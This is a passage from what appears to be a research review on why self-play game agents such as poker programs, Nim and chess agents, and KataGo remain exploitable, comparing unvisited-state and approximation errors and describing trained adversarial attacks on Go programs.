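The reversals seen in Leduc hold'em don't seem to be common in limit hold'em, where larger abstractions gave less exploitable strategies across four ways of building them. But as CFR ran for longer, its strategy's exploitability in the real game fell quickly and then slowly rose, even though the strategy kept getting closer to an equilibrium of the abstract game. Johanson and colleagues call this a form of overfitting. The program was learning to play well against an opponent restricted to the same abstraction, and some of what it learned made it play worse against unrestricted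 opponents.

### Splitting the total with CFR-BR

In *Finding Optimal Abstract Strategies in Extensive-Form Games*, Johanson, Bard and colleagues (2012) introduced CFR-BR, a training method in which only the program is limited to an abstraction. The program updates its strategy with CFR, while the opponent sees every card and plays a best response in each round of training. A best response never has any regret, so the usual convergence proof still applies, and the program's average strategy converges to an equilibrium strategy for this game. By definition, that is the least exploitable strategy the abstraction can express.

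Computing a full best response in every round would be far too slow. CFR-BR therefore uses ordinary CFR for the opponent in the early betting rounds, samples the shared cards, and computes a best response only for the part of the game that follows them. It then discards that part. In limit hold'em, this reduced the memory needed for the opponent from 140 terabytes to about one gigabyte.

CFR-BR lets researchers divide a program's exploitability into two parts. The exploitability that remains after CFR-BR is approximation error, since no strategy within the abstraction is less exploitable. Any additional exploitability under ordinary CFR comes from the training opponent. The figures below are in mbb/g, and the small game is a version of hold'em that ends after two betting rounds.

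| Game and abstraction | Ordinary CFR | CFR-BR | Difference | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small game, 5 buckets | 143.9 | 81.3 | 62.6 | 43% |
| Small game, 570 buckets | 102.9 | 25.4 | 77.5 | 75% |
| Limit hold'em, 10 buckets | 305.0 | 92.6 | 212.4 | 70% |
| Limit hold'em, 9,000 buckets | 289.3 | 60.7 | 228.6 | 79% |
| Limit hold'em, Hyperborean 2011 | 104.4 | 41.2 | 63.2 | 61% |

In every row but the first, most of the exploitability came from the opponent the program trained against. Hyperborean 2011 was a competition program with 5.8 billion information sets, about 100 times as many as the other two limit hold'em abstractions. CFR-BR may still have been improving in this abstraction when training ended, so the true approximation error could be below 41.2 mbb/g and the share due to the training opponent above 61%. Johanson and colleagues also trained a strategy with two buckets,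 small enough to fit on a floppy disk. It was exploitable for 218 mbb/g, less than most of the 2010 competition programs were in the 2011 study.

The difference column fits the definition of a coverage error, because the mistake disappears when the same agent trains against a better range of play. But unvisited states are a poor explanation for it. Training included every legal bet in limit hold'em and used real deals, so ordinary CFR could already reach any combination of cards and bets. It lacked an opponent who would, say, bet with only the strongest hands in a bucket, and so reach the same states in very different proportions. This matches Cui and Du's condition for learning from recorded games, which requires the data to pair the equilibrium strategy with everything the other player might do.

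The CFR-BR strategies, which were trained against a best response, lost direct matches to ordinary CFR strategies with the same abstraction by 17 to 26 mbb/g. They also lost more heavily to Hyperborean 2011 than the ordinary strategies did. A developer choosing by match results would therefore have picked the ordinary strategies, even though they were more exploitable.

### No-limit programs and bets outside the tree

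No-limit hold'em has more than 10¹⁶⁰ decision points in the competition version, far too many to compute an exact best response. In *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, Lisý and Bowling (2016) instead measured a lower bound on how much an opponent could win from a program, using a simple attacker called local best response. The attacker can query the program's strategy. After each of the program's actions, it uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of every private hand the program could hold. It then estimates what each of its options would earn, assuming that either the program folds at once or both players check and call to the end, and takes the option with the highest estimate. It works with the exact cards and doesn't group similar hands into buckets.

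The table gives its winnings in mbb/g against three competition programs and a fourth with no card abstraction. The fourth program can only fold, call, bet the pot or go all-in. In the last two rows, the attacker only checks or calls during the first two betting rounds.

| Attacker's options | Hyperborean 2014 | Slumbot 2016 | Act1 | No card abstraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold and call | 721 | 522 | 407 | −424 |
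| Fold, call, pot-sized bet, all-in | 3,852 | 4,020 | 2,597 | −536 |
| 56 bet sizes | 4,675 | 3,763 | 3,302 | 2,403 |

Each competition program would have lost at least four times as much against its worst opponent as by folding every hand. Matches between the leading programs were decided by less than 24 mbb/g.

Hyperborean 2014 lost 4,789 mbb/g to an attacker that used only bet sizes from Hyperborean's own abstraction, about as much as it lost to one that could use all 56 bet sizes. Unfamiliar bets were therefore not its main problem, and Lisý and Bowling conclude that card abstraction causes considerably more exploitability than betting abstraction. Their test doesn't separate the effect of merging Hyperborean's own hands from the effect of training it against an opponent whose hands were also merged. In limit hold'em, the opponent's merged hands usually had the larger effect.

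The program without card abstraction separates the errors much more cleanly. When opponents were limited to the program's own four options, an exact best response won 90 mbb/g, and the attacker, which looks only one action ahead, lost. The same attacker won 2,403 mbb/g with 56 bet sizes and 1,849 with seven well-chosen options. The program could tell every hand apart and had come close to solving its training game, so nearly all of this loss came from bets that the training game left out. A more careful translation method, which randomizes between nearby bets, reduced the loss to 1,981, with a margin of error of 224. Translating unfamiliar bets more carefully therefore helped somewhat, but it was a poor substitute for training on them.

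All of these figures are minimums, and some may be far below the true exploitability. Against Hyperborean 2014, the attacker won only 574 mbb/g when it used all 56 bet sizes from the first round, because it bet too much too early. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) ran local best response against a random player in a reduced no-limit game where that player's true exploitability is known, and the method recovered 65% of it.

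### Cepheus and Libratus

Cepheus, which Bowling and colleagues announced in 2015, played limit hold'em without the abstraction. It used CFR+, a faster variant of CFR, on all 1.38 × 10¹³ information sets that remain after removing symmetries. Compression reduced storage to under 11 terabytes. Tammelin, Burch and colleagues report in *Solving Heads-up Limit Texas Hold'em* that the computation ran on 4,800 processors for 68 days.

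Bowling and colleagues call a strategy an essential solution if its exploitability is below 1 mbb/g (a thousandth of a big blind per game). They based this threshold on a lifetime of poker, which they took to be 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years, or about 61 million hands. The result of a single hand has a standard deviation of around 5 big blinds, so even a perfect opponent who gained 1 mbb/g would have about a 1-in-20 chance of finishing that lifetime behind. Cepheus met this standard, whereas the best strategy within Hyperborean's abstraction had been exploitable for 41 mbb/g.

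Cepheus removed merged hands and the limited training opponent together, so we can't use it to determine which mattered more. But it shows that self-play doesn't inherently leave weaknesses. Cepheus had a separate entry for every information set and its updates covered the whole tree, which left almost nothing to exploit.

This approach is infeasible for no-limit hold'em. Libratus, which Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm built at Carnegie Mellon University, kept an abstraction and corrected for its errors during play. In January 2017 it beat four leading professionals over 120,000 hands. It started from a blueprint, a strategy that a version of CFR had computed in advance for an abstraction of the whole game. In the later betting rounds, it built a smaller game that began from the current situation and included the opponent's actual bet, rather than translating an unfamiliar bet into a familiar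 one. It solved that game before replying, and constrained the solution so that, in theory, the opponent could gain nothing over the blueprint by steering into that part of the game.

In the early rounds, Libratus relied mainly on the blueprint, and the professionals looked for bet sizes that it handled badly. Each night, the program selected sizes that the professionals had used often and that were far from any in the blueprint, then computed strategies for those branches and added them to the blueprint.

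These overnight repairs support the coverage explanation quite directly, because they added states to the game that the program had solved. The live solving is less clear evidence, because the games it solved also separated hands more finely than the blueprint did, so it corrected some merged hands along with the missing bets. We also can't tell from the match result how exploitable Libratus was before or after the repairs, because the professionals could try only a limited number of bet sizes, and a best response might have used one that none of them thought of.

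### Neural networks in place of tables

Deep CFR replaces the table with neural networks, which makes a poker program more like a Go program. It samples parts of the game tree and trains a network to predict the regret of each action from the cards and the betting, including in situations it never sampled. *Single Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Steinberger, 2019) notes that experts then no longer need to design an abstraction. But the two errors also become harder to separate, because a wrong prediction in a rare situation could come from too few samples there or from a poor fit to those samples.

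Steinberger's variant of Deep CFR removes one source of approximation error. Deep CFR trains a second network to imitate the average of its strategies over all rounds. The variant skips this network and plays directly from the regret networks saved in each round, without covering any more of the game. In Steinberger's tests, it was less exploitable than Deep CFR and beat it in direct play. At least some of Deep CFR's weakness was therefore approximation error, though the comparison doesn't show how much of the rest came from sampling.

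*Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) uses Leduc hold'em, which is small enough for a program to traverse the whole game tree and calculate exact figures. One test shifts an equilibrium strategy's probabilities at every decision point, so the altered strategy contains no single large mistake. A best response still won between 0.20 and 1.84 chips a hand against such strategies, compared with about 6.1 against the most exploitable strategy possible. Exploitability can therefore come from many small errors across the game rather than from a particular kind of position.

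For larger games, researchers train attackers. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) did this for Solly, a self-play agent for the bluffing game Liar's Poker. Attackers earned about 1.0 units a round against an early version of Solly and about 0.25 against later versions. A player who won every round with a successful bid would earn 2. The weaknesses shrank as self-play continued, or at least became harder for this kind of attacker to find.

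*Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians* (Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) addresses missing bets in no-limit hold'em with an agent that has no fixed list of bet sizes. At each decision, a network outputs several bell curves over the possible amounts and a probability for each curve, and self-play adjusts all of them. After training on a single graphics processor, the agent played on par with the latest version of Slumbot. It can still miss bet sizes, because the training data doesn't include amounts that neither copy tries in self-play. The curves also introduce a new approximation error, since a few of them can't represent every possible mixture of bets. In one of the paper's small test games, Kubíček and colleagues found that a rival method came closer to equilibrium because it kept adding curves as it trained.

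Parity with Slumbot is also a match result, which doesn't measure how exploitable a program is. The 2016 version of Slumbot was competitive in matches but lost about 4,000 mbb/g to local best response. Limit hold'em is essentially solved. Programs have beaten leading professionals at full no-limit hold'em, but the game is still far too large to compute an exact best response.

### Why the split may not carry over to Go

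CFR-BR can measure approximation error because a poker abstraction fixes the set of strategies a program can play, and the method provably finds the best one. A Go network has no comparable list of which positions it treats as the same. Some setting of its weights might judge a loop of stones correctly, but training might never find that setting. If a mistake persists after more training, the cause could therefore be the network's design or the way training adjusts its weights, and Go has no exact best-response calculation to show which.

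A poker program that stores its strategy in a table can also change one entry without affecting the others. Training a Go network further on groups that form loops, however, changes weights it also uses to evaluate every other group.

Exploitability behaves differently in poker and Go. In poker it is the rate at which a player loses chips, and fixing one weakness usually lowers it. In Go, one reliable winning plan against a program takes its exploitability almost to the maximum. If a program has two weaknesses and an attacker can win 97% of games with either, fixing only one leaves its exploitability unchanged. Subtracting one exploitability figure from another, as CFR-BR allows in poker, would then make the fixed weakness look as if it had never mattered. Timbers and colleagues make a similar point about chess, where a strong program that loses to one clever line of play is exactly as exploitable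 as a program that always resigns. They suggest measuring how much training an attacker needs to win.

The poker finding most likely to apply to Go is that a program's training opponent can matter more than the program's own limits. A Go program in self-play also trains against a limited opponent, a copy with the same blind spots. The parallel is imperfect because the restricted poker opponents could not make the damaging bets at all, whereas a copy of KataGo can play any legal move but rates some too low to try.

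## Neural self-play agents in games with known answers

Go has not been solved, so researchers usually discover a Go program's misjudgements only when it loses. In some smaller games, a formula or a stored table gives the correct moves, so researchers can count a neural agent's mistakes directly, including ones that no opponent has found.

### Nim and the parity rule

Nim starts with several heaps of counters. Players take turns removing any number of counters from one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Who can win depends on the number of ones in each column when the heap sizes are written in binary. If every count is even, the player to move loses against correct play. Otherwise, that player can win by making every count even. With heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 (0001, 0011, 0101, 0111 and 1001), the last column has five ones and the first has one. Taking the whole heap of nine makes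 every count even.

The rule therefore depends on parity (whether a number is odd or even). Adding or removing one counter can reverse the result, and a player who can't see one of the heaps can tell almost nothing from the others about who is winning. In Go, by contrast, a player can usually get some idea of who is ahead from part of the board.

In *Impartial Games*, Zhou and Riis (2022) trained Nim agents with the method of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned Go, chess and shogi entirely from self-play. As in KataGo, a policy network and a value network guide a search. They used a type of network that reads the board as a sequence of counters and can in theory compute parity exactly. Because the correct moves in Nim are known, they could check whether the policy network's top-rated move was correct and whether the value network predicted the right winner.

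| Heaps | States | Visits per move | Policy network | Value network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | 50 | Well above random choice | 90% correct |
| 6 | 46,080 | 60 | Much smaller lead over random choice | Just over 60% |
| 7 | 645,120 | 100 | Close to random choice | About 50% |

The policy results are better evidence than the value figures. With five heaps, 384 of the 3,840 positions are lost for the player to move, so a network that predicted a win in every position would also be 90% correct.

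The agent never learned how to play the seven-heap starting position. The policy network spread its probability almost evenly over the legal moves, the value network rated the resulting positions as roughly even, and a search of more than four million visits failed to identify any of the three winning moves. Every seven-heap training game starts from this position, so too few visits to it can't be the reason. But learning to play it depends on judging later positions, and training probably reached few of those often. If each of about 500 training rounds used 100 games of typical random length, seven-heap training made around 800,000 visits to 645,120 states, an average of just over one per state. The same estimate for five heaps is about 130 visits per state. The decline from five heaps to seven therefore confounds poor coverage with the difficulty of parity.

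The five-heap game separates the two explanations better, and Zhou and Riis ran two controls on it. In one, they replaced both networks with lookup tables that have a separate entry for each state, and left the rest of the training unchanged. The policy table reached 80% accuracy, about twice that of the policy network. Self-play evidently provided enough information to choose correctly in most states, so the network's extra mistakes look like approximation error. The comparison is imperfect because each agent generated its own training games and may have visited different states. The value table was also about 80% accurate, no better than the value network, so the evidence for approximation error is limited to the choice of moves.

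The other control kept the same heaps but gave each player their own set, which removes parity from the game. The best strategy is then to take one counter at a time, and the network learned it within ten training rounds. This mainly rules out a fault in the code or in how the network processes the board, because a game in which the same move is always right is easier in many ways besides lacking parity.

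Search did not always fix the policy network's mistakes. With heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, the only winning move is to take seven counters from the last heap, but the policy network put 97.4% of its probability on taking eight. The value network correctly rated taking eight as losing, yet after more than four million visits the search had tried the winning move only about nine times.

A network can represent the rule, at least on a small board. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026) reports a network with 3,843 parameters that is correct on all 512 states of one version of Nim, without a lookup table. Its title indicates that the weights were programmed rather than learned. If a network can also represent the rule for the five-heap game, the approximation error there comes from training rather than from a limit on what the network can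 express. But in Connect Four on a 4-by-5 board, the hand-built part of the network handled only 99.28% of 104,399 states, and the remaining 751 needed individual corrections.

Mistakes in Nim also don't always make an agent exploitable. Suppose the game starts with one heap of two counters and 100 heaps of one. The first player wins by taking the heap of two, because every later move removes a single counter and neither player can change the outcome. An agent that has memorized that first move always wins when it goes first, even if it can't judge other positions from the same game. Zhou and Riis call such an agent a "champion" and one that plays correctly in every legal position an "expert". An agent's exploitability depends only on how far it falls short of being a champion.

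### Leela Chess Zero and endgame tablebases

Endgame tablebases list the result of perfect play for every chess position with up to seven pieces, counting the kings. Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, used them to test Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that follows AlphaZero's method. They tested it on every distinct position in nine endings with three or four pieces, except positions where all moves lead to the same result. A move counted as a mistake if it turned a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss, but not if it only delayed a win.

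They compared a weak network, saved after only 60 updates, with a strong one from much later in the same self-play training run. The table converts their counts for the four-piece endings into mistakes per million positions. Each side also has a king.

| Ending | Weak network alone | Strong network alone | Strong network, 400 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pawn against pawn | 100,300 | 4,412 | 89 |
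| Queen against rook | 89,300 | 2,539 | 29 |
| Pawn against rook | 116,600 | 2,398 | 36 |
| Queen against queen | 85,500 | 1,496 | 18 |
| Pawn against queen | 104,100 | 1,419 | 3 |
| Rook against rook | 73,000 | 104 | 0 |

In the three-piece endings, the strong network made five mistakes in 54,031 positions, and none when it used search. Most of the weak network's mistakes were therefore not permanent, but we can't credit the improvement to training alone because the strong network was also larger.

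The mistakes weren't concentrated in the endings with the fewest positions. The strong network's error rate was about 40 times as high in pawn against pawn as in rook against rook, even though pawn against pawn has almost twice as many positions. Haque and colleagues also grouped the positions within an ending by how many moves remained until checkmate under best play (for drawn positions, they used the longest such count after a losing move). In this comparison, the network alone did make more mistakes in groups with few positions, even when checkmate was close. In queen against rook, where only about 3.5% of positions are draws, it made mistakes in 2.01% of the drawn positions tested and 0.15% of the winning ones.

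This looks like a coverage effect, but the study measured how rare positions are in the tablebase, not in Leela's training games. The two may differ a lot, since strong players avoid many legal positions. Rare positions may also be exceptions to the usual pattern, such as a draw in an ending that the side with the queen normally wins, which could make them hard for a network however often it trains on them. Haque and colleagues left counting the training positions to future work.

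Searching 400 positions per move removed at least about 98% of the strong network's mistakes in every endgame. The remaining mistakes all occurred far from checkmate and no longer correlated with how rare the position was. This fits the expectation that search helps most when it can follow a tactical sequence to its end.

Haque's thesis, also titled *On the Road to Perfection?* (2021), added a five-piece ending, queen and rook against queen. In a sample of 830,716 positions, the strong network alone made mistakes in 1.86%, compared with an average of 0.23% in the four-piece endings. With a search of 1,600 visits, the rate fell to 0.028%, but search occasionally led to a worse move. In one position, the network's first choice was a winning move, but the search switched to a drawing move after 36 visits and didn't return to a winning one until about 80,000. The value network overrated many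 of the positions that followed the drawing move, so averaging its estimates preserved the error.

### Go-Exploit

Researchers can test the coverage explanation more directly by changing where training games begin. AlphaZero always begins from the normal starting position and picks its moves at random only early in the game, so it explores later positions less. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (Trudeau and Bowling, 2023) introduced Go-Exploit, which begins each training game either from the normal starting position or from a position drawn at random from an archive. Two versions archive positions that occurred in earlier games, and two archive positions that the search examined, including ones that no game reached.

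Trudeau and Bowling compared Go-Exploit with a baseline of AlphaZero, which ran in the same code with separately tuned settings. They trained each method 30 times on Connect Four and on 9-by-9 Go. By the end of training, the four versions of Go-Exploit scored 59–64% against AlphaZero in Connect Four and 64–67% in Go. They had scored 75–80% a third of the way through the Go training, so AlphaZero narrowed the gap. Against a fixed reference opponent in Go, both methods eventually reached similar win rates.

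Go-Exploit visited more distinct positions than AlphaZero, especially late in the game, and its value network predicted results more accurately. In games of 9-by-9 Go from the normal opening, its mean squared error was 0.21–0.24, compared with 0.29 for AlphaZero. On positions that came up only in search, its error was 0.17–0.18, compared with 0.24. But each agent's error was measured on its own games, so the two weren't tested on the same positions.

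The gains also have another possible cause. Games that begin partway through are shorter, so Go-Exploit finished about twice as many as AlphaZero between network updates (147 or more in Go, against 75). All the positions in one game share a single result, so more games give the value network more independent results to learn from. This alone might have improved Go-Exploit, even if its positions had been no more varied. A fairer test would give AlphaZero the same number of finished games. The study also measured win rates, not exploitability, although Trudeau and Bowling could have checked individual moves in Connect Four, which is solved.

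### Training from unusual chess positions

In *Diversifying AI*, Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023) ran a cleaner test in chess, using two sets of puzzles that are hard for strong programs. The Challenge set has 15 puzzles that each require several correct moves. The Penrose set has 53 positions, including fortresses, where the weaker side holds a draw because the stronger side can't break through. They had AlphaZero start self-play games from the puzzle positions, without showing it the solutions. Each agent searched one million positions before answering.

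| AlphaZero's training | Challenge set solved | Penrose set solved |
|---|---|---|
| Normal openings only | 12% | 4% |
| Also from the puzzle positions | 76% | 96% |
| Also from intermediate positions in the puzzles | 88% | 96% |
| Also with more random choice of moves | 94% | 96% |

Most of these were therefore coverage errors. In the paper's Penrose examples, the retrained network also evaluated the positions correctly before any search. The last two rows suggest that a good starting position isn't always enough. In a long puzzle, self-play also has to find the right continuation before the network can learn from it.

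To check for memorization, Zahavy and colleagues split the Penrose set at random, trained AlphaZero on one part and tested it on the other. It solved 88% of the held-out positions. When trained on one Penrose position and tested on another, it solved only 12%. So what it learned carried over to similar positions but not much further. As with loops in Go, whether the failure in the second test counts as a coverage error depends on how broadly one defines a kind of position.

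The main experiment in the paper tried to get variety without choosing positions by hand. Zahavy and colleagues trained a team of ten players within one network, using an extra input to tell the network which player it was. One player aimed only to win. The others received the reward

r = (1 − λ) · r_d + λ · r_e

where r_e is the game result, λ sets its weight, and r_d rewards a player for putting its pieces in different places from its most similar teammate. Once the two differ by a set amount, r_d falls to zero and the player can concentrate on winning.

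The team played as many training games in total as the AlphaZero baseline. Its best player was 30 Elo points stronger than AlphaZero, an expected score of about 54%. Choosing a suitable player for each opening raised the advantage to 50 points, or about 57%. The team also solved more puzzles, this time without training on them. But this result combines the effect of more varied training positions, which came from the players' different styles, with the effect of having several players' answers to choose from. The extra gain from choosing among players could arise even if none of them had learned to judge positions better.

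### From small games to large ones

The lookup table in five-heap Nim and the puzzle starts in chess come closest to isolating one source of error. The table changed how the agent stored what it learned, and its result suggests approximation error. The puzzle starts changed which positions the agent learned from, and their result suggests unvisited states. Both can be right because they concern different mistakes. A network can learn many fortresses from examples and still struggle with parity. The results from seven-heap Nim, the tablebases, Go-Exploit and the diverse team are consistent with either explanation.

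Nim is an extreme case because an approximation of its rule is almost useless for judging positions, whereas a Go network can judge most positions well from patterns that are only roughly right. The Nim result shows that ample coverage doesn't guarantee correct play, but not how often such failures occur in Go. Zhou and Riis also tested only one type of network, and they suggest that a network that ignores the order of the heaps might do better.

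The tablebase figures are also hard to extrapolate to full chess. Leela's error rate without search rose about eightfold between the four-piece endings and the five-piece one, but chess starts with 32 pieces, and many tablebase positions would never arise against a competent opponent. The puzzle experiment used full chess, so size is less of a concern, but the puzzles stayed fixed while the agent trained on them. An attacker can look for a new kind of position after each repair, and an agent that solved only 12% of the puzzles of an unfamiliar kind might still lose to such an attacker.

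## Trained attackers against Go programs

Researchers have no known answers to check a Go program's moves against, so they look for its mistakes by training a second program to beat it. The resulting games show where the first program fails. It is harder to establish whether the failures come from unvisited states or from approximation error, but some details of the attacks favour one explanation over the other.

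### Training an adversary

Wang and colleagues trained an adversary on games against a fixed copy of KataGo, the victim. They used only the adversary's turns as training data, because training on the victim's turns would teach the adversary to play like KataGo.

When the adversary's search reaches the victim's turn, it queries the victim's policy network and samples a reply from the probabilities the network returns. On its own turns, it uses the ordinary search formula. In self-play, by contrast, an agent predicts its opponent's replies with its own network. The attacker must therefore be able to run the victim's network on any position, but it doesn't need to see the weights.

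This shortcut treats the victim as if it never searched. A more accurate version runs the victim's whole search at each of the victim's turns, but against a victim with 4,096 visits, the adversary's search then takes about 4,096 times as much compute.

An untrained adversary would lose almost every game to KataGo at full strength and would learn little. Wang and colleagues therefore used a curriculum that started the adversary against an early copy of KataGo and moved it to a later one each time it won more than half of its games. For the cyclic attack, they then raised the strongest copy's visits in steps from 1 to 131,072, mostly requiring a 75% win rate before each increase. Training this adversary took about a million games and 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

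### The pass attack

In Go, a player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. Each side then scores its own stones plus the empty areas that border only its stones. Before scoring, human players remove dead stones, which could not escape capture if play continued. The Tromp-Taylor computer rules used in these experiments leave most dead stones on the board, so a few stray enemy stones can stop a large area from counting unless its owner captures them before the game ends.

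The first adversary exploited this. It secured one corner and scattered weak stones over the rest of the board. KataGo, playing without search, passed while those stones were still there, and the adversary then passed too and won on points. It won 99.9% of its games this way. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning after its final move was always above 99.5%, and its predicted margin of victory averaged 134.5 points. The adversary's next move ended each game, and KataGo lost by an average of 86 points.

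Lan, Zhang and colleagues objected in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* (2022) that this adversary wins only because of Tromp-Taylor scoring and loses under the rules people normally use. But KataGo had trained under Tromp-Taylor rules, among others, and its network receives the current rules as an input. Its creator estimated that between a few percent and 20% of its training games used Tromp-Taylor rules, depending on which minor variants one counts. KataGo may still not have encountered the adversary's positions in training.

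Results from much simpler attackers support that explanation. An early copy of KataGo without search lost every game to an opponent that played random moves. When Wang and colleagues stopped this copy from passing too soon, the random player never won. Unusual play was therefore enough to trigger the mistake without an opponent trained to cause it. The strongest copy did better, but as Black it still lost 45% of its games to an opponent that played randomly near the edge.

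These results favour coverage error, because two copies of a strong program would rarely fill the board with dead stones. The most direct test would have been to retrain KataGo on such games, but Wang and colleagues instead blocked the attack with a hand-written rule.

Search also stopped the attack once KataGo used 32 visits. At eight visits, the adversary's win rate fell to 15%, or to 88% if the adversary modelled KataGo's search accurately. This doesn't help show whether the exploit came from unvisited states or approximation error, because the game ends right after the mistake, so even a short search can reach the final score and use that instead of the network's estimate.

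### The cyclic attack move by move

The hand-written rule lets KataGo pass only when all its remaining legal moves lie inside territory it cannot lose. The first adversary lost all 1,600 games against this defended version. Wang and colleagues then trained a new adversary against it, and this one found the cyclic attack.

In one typical game, KataGo plays Black with 1,600 visits. The adversary opens badly and is well behind by move 9. At move 20 it starts a small group that a strong player would normally consider dead. Elsewhere it plays mostly near the edges and leaves the centre to KataGo. KataGo's stones surround the small group and connect on its far side, forming the loop.

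At move 74, the adversary begins to surround the loop from outside. Over more than 100 moves, it traps the loop between the stones inside it and the stones around it. KataGo could save the loop with a simple move any time before move 189. Wang and colleagues think that someone with only a few months of Go experience might find such a move. KataGo plays elsewhere, and after move 189 it can no longer save the loop or win the game.

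In games like this, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game. The estimate then drops sharply, often one move before the capture. This confidence fits either explanation, because a network can be confidently wrong about positions missing from its training data and about positions it was trained on but cannot evaluate correctly.

The adversary's value network is more informative, as it was for the pass attack. Its estimates in these games change more slowly and are less extreme than KataGo's, so a network of KataGo's general design can learn to evaluate at least some cyclic positions better than KataGo does. This favours coverage error. But the adversary also makes mistakes. In four of ten lost games that an expert examined, it could have captured the loop immediately or on its next turn but let it escape. One reason was that its search did not account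 for KataGo looking ahead and defending. Wang and colleagues say the adversary may also misjudge loops.

The adversary's earlier strategies suggest that KataGo's weakness extends beyond loops. About 40% of the way through training, the adversary was already beating KataGo, playing without search, by capturing large groups that had few liberties left. Most of these groups were not loops. Large groups are common in Go, so this slightly favours approximation error. However, the adversary also surrounded these groups with unusually many single stones that KataGo could have captured, so the positions were not ordinary.

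A less likely explanation is that KataGo learned to handle loops early in training and later forgot how. The cyclic attack worked well against a copy from about a quarter of the way through training but poorly against a much earlier, weaker copy. After studying the games, Wang and colleagues' expert concluded that the early copy probably did not detect the danger either. It seemed to play many unnecessary defensive moves, as human beginners do, and some happened to save the group.

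### How much search helps

The cyclic attack keeps working at much higher levels of KataGo search than the pass attack does. The table shows the adversary's results against KataGo without the passing rule, with the adversary always using 600 visits per move.

| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
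| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a high-end home computer. The last two rows cover only 50 games each, so the difference between 82% and 72% could be chance, but both are clearly below 97.3%. At ten million visits, KataGo also ran 1,024 searches in parallel to save time, which tends to make a program play worse than it would with the same number of visits and fewer parallel searches.

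These win rates don't show whether search helps KataGo judge loops or just makes it less likely to form them. To find out, Wang and colleagues took ten positions from games that KataGo, playing with 1,600 visits, had lost to an older version of the adversary. Each was the last position in its game from which KataGo could still win. With 500,000 visits, KataGo preferred a winning move in eight of the ten, so search does improve its play in cyclic positions.

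The adversary partly made up for this by setting its traps earlier. In a sample of 25 games from each group, the average gap between KataGo's last chance to prevent a capture and the quickest capture was 6.4 moves in the earlier games and 8.4 moves in games where KataGo used ten million visits. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost at one million visits, it still chose a losing move after one billion visits.

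So the network's errors here go beyond scattered ones that averaging would cancel. Either it misjudges most of the positions between KataGo's last chance to prevent the capture and the capture itself, or it rates the saving move so low that the search neglects it. Either problem could come from unvisited states or from approximation error.

### Transfer to other programs and to a human player

Wang and colleagues also ran the cyclic adversary, without further training, against two other strong Go programs. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero with 40,000 visits, and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo with 80,000. These rates probably understate how vulnerable the two programs are to cyclic attacks, because the adversary's search still predicted KataGo's replies instead of its actual opponent's.

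A human expert on the team reports using the attack to win 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program on a public Go server. He also won games in which the program began with three, five and nine extra stones. A professional with a nine-stone advantage would be almost certain to win against any opponent. The expert also beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits each. Wang and colleagues report that other players have since used the attack against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, FineArt and Sai.

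The human wins show that the attack doesn't depend on an exact arrangement of stones. A person can learn the general plan and carry it out against different replies, so the programs must misjudge a fairly broad kind of position. The attack's transfer between programs suggests that their errors share a cause. But these programs share self-play training and convolutional networks, so the cause could be positions missing from training, a weakness in the networks, or both.

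### Learned best responses to AlphaZero

Timbers and colleagues independently developed a similar attack, called approximate best response. It also keeps the victim fixed and uses the victim's policy network in the attacker's search. They first tested the method on games small enough to calculate exploitability exactly. Against agents trained with a standard learning method, it found 93% of the true exploitability in Leduc hold'em and 97% in Liar's Dice.

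In Go, they attacked a version of AlphaZero they had trained themselves. The attacker learned to beat it at every level of search they tried, but took longer to find the weakness when AlphaZero searched more. Like Wang and colleagues' first adversary, the attacker relied on AlphaZero passing while dead stones remained on the board. In the later version of the study, which Wang and colleagues cite, the attacker won 90% of games against AlphaZero without search and 65% against it with 800 visits.

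Timbers and colleagues' best guess is that AlphaZero met boards like these only at the very start of self-play and later forgot that passing would lose. They don't report testing this by running the attack on earlier copies of this AlphaZero.

The paper also describes how search failed to correct the mistake. The policy network gave passing such a low probability that the search didn't explore it until late in the game. When it did, the value network rated passing as a certain win, so the search visited it many times. In one case, the estimated chance of winning eventually fell to 23%, but passing had already collected so many visits that AlphaZero chose it anyway.

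In chess, the attacker beat a copy of AlphaZero from early in training but not later copies. This is weak evidence that the later copies were sound. Timbers and colleagues think the attacker never won enough games against them to start learning, so it might have missed a weakness.

### Unusual activations in simulated robots

If unfamiliar positions cause these losses, the activity inside a victim's network should be unusual during an attack. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues measured this in *Adversarial Policies* (2019), using contests between simulated robots. Wang and colleagues later based their attack on the one in that paper. The victims had trained by self-play against randomly chosen older versions of their opponents. Each adversary trained for less than 3% as long as its victim.

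In one contest, a runner tries to cross a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. An ordinary blocker won 47% of the time, while the adversary won 86% without ever standing up. It fell to the ground in a contorted pose, and the runner fell over without being touched. When Gleave and colleagues hid the adversary's position from the runner, the runner won 99% of the time, so it had been losing because of how it reacted to what it saw.

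Gleave and colleagues then recorded the activations of the victims' policy networks, meaning the numbers the networks' units produce while the robots play. They fitted a statistical model to the activations from games against a normal opponent and used it to calculate how likely other activations were. The victims' activations in games against the adversaries were the least likely, which fits the coverage explanation.

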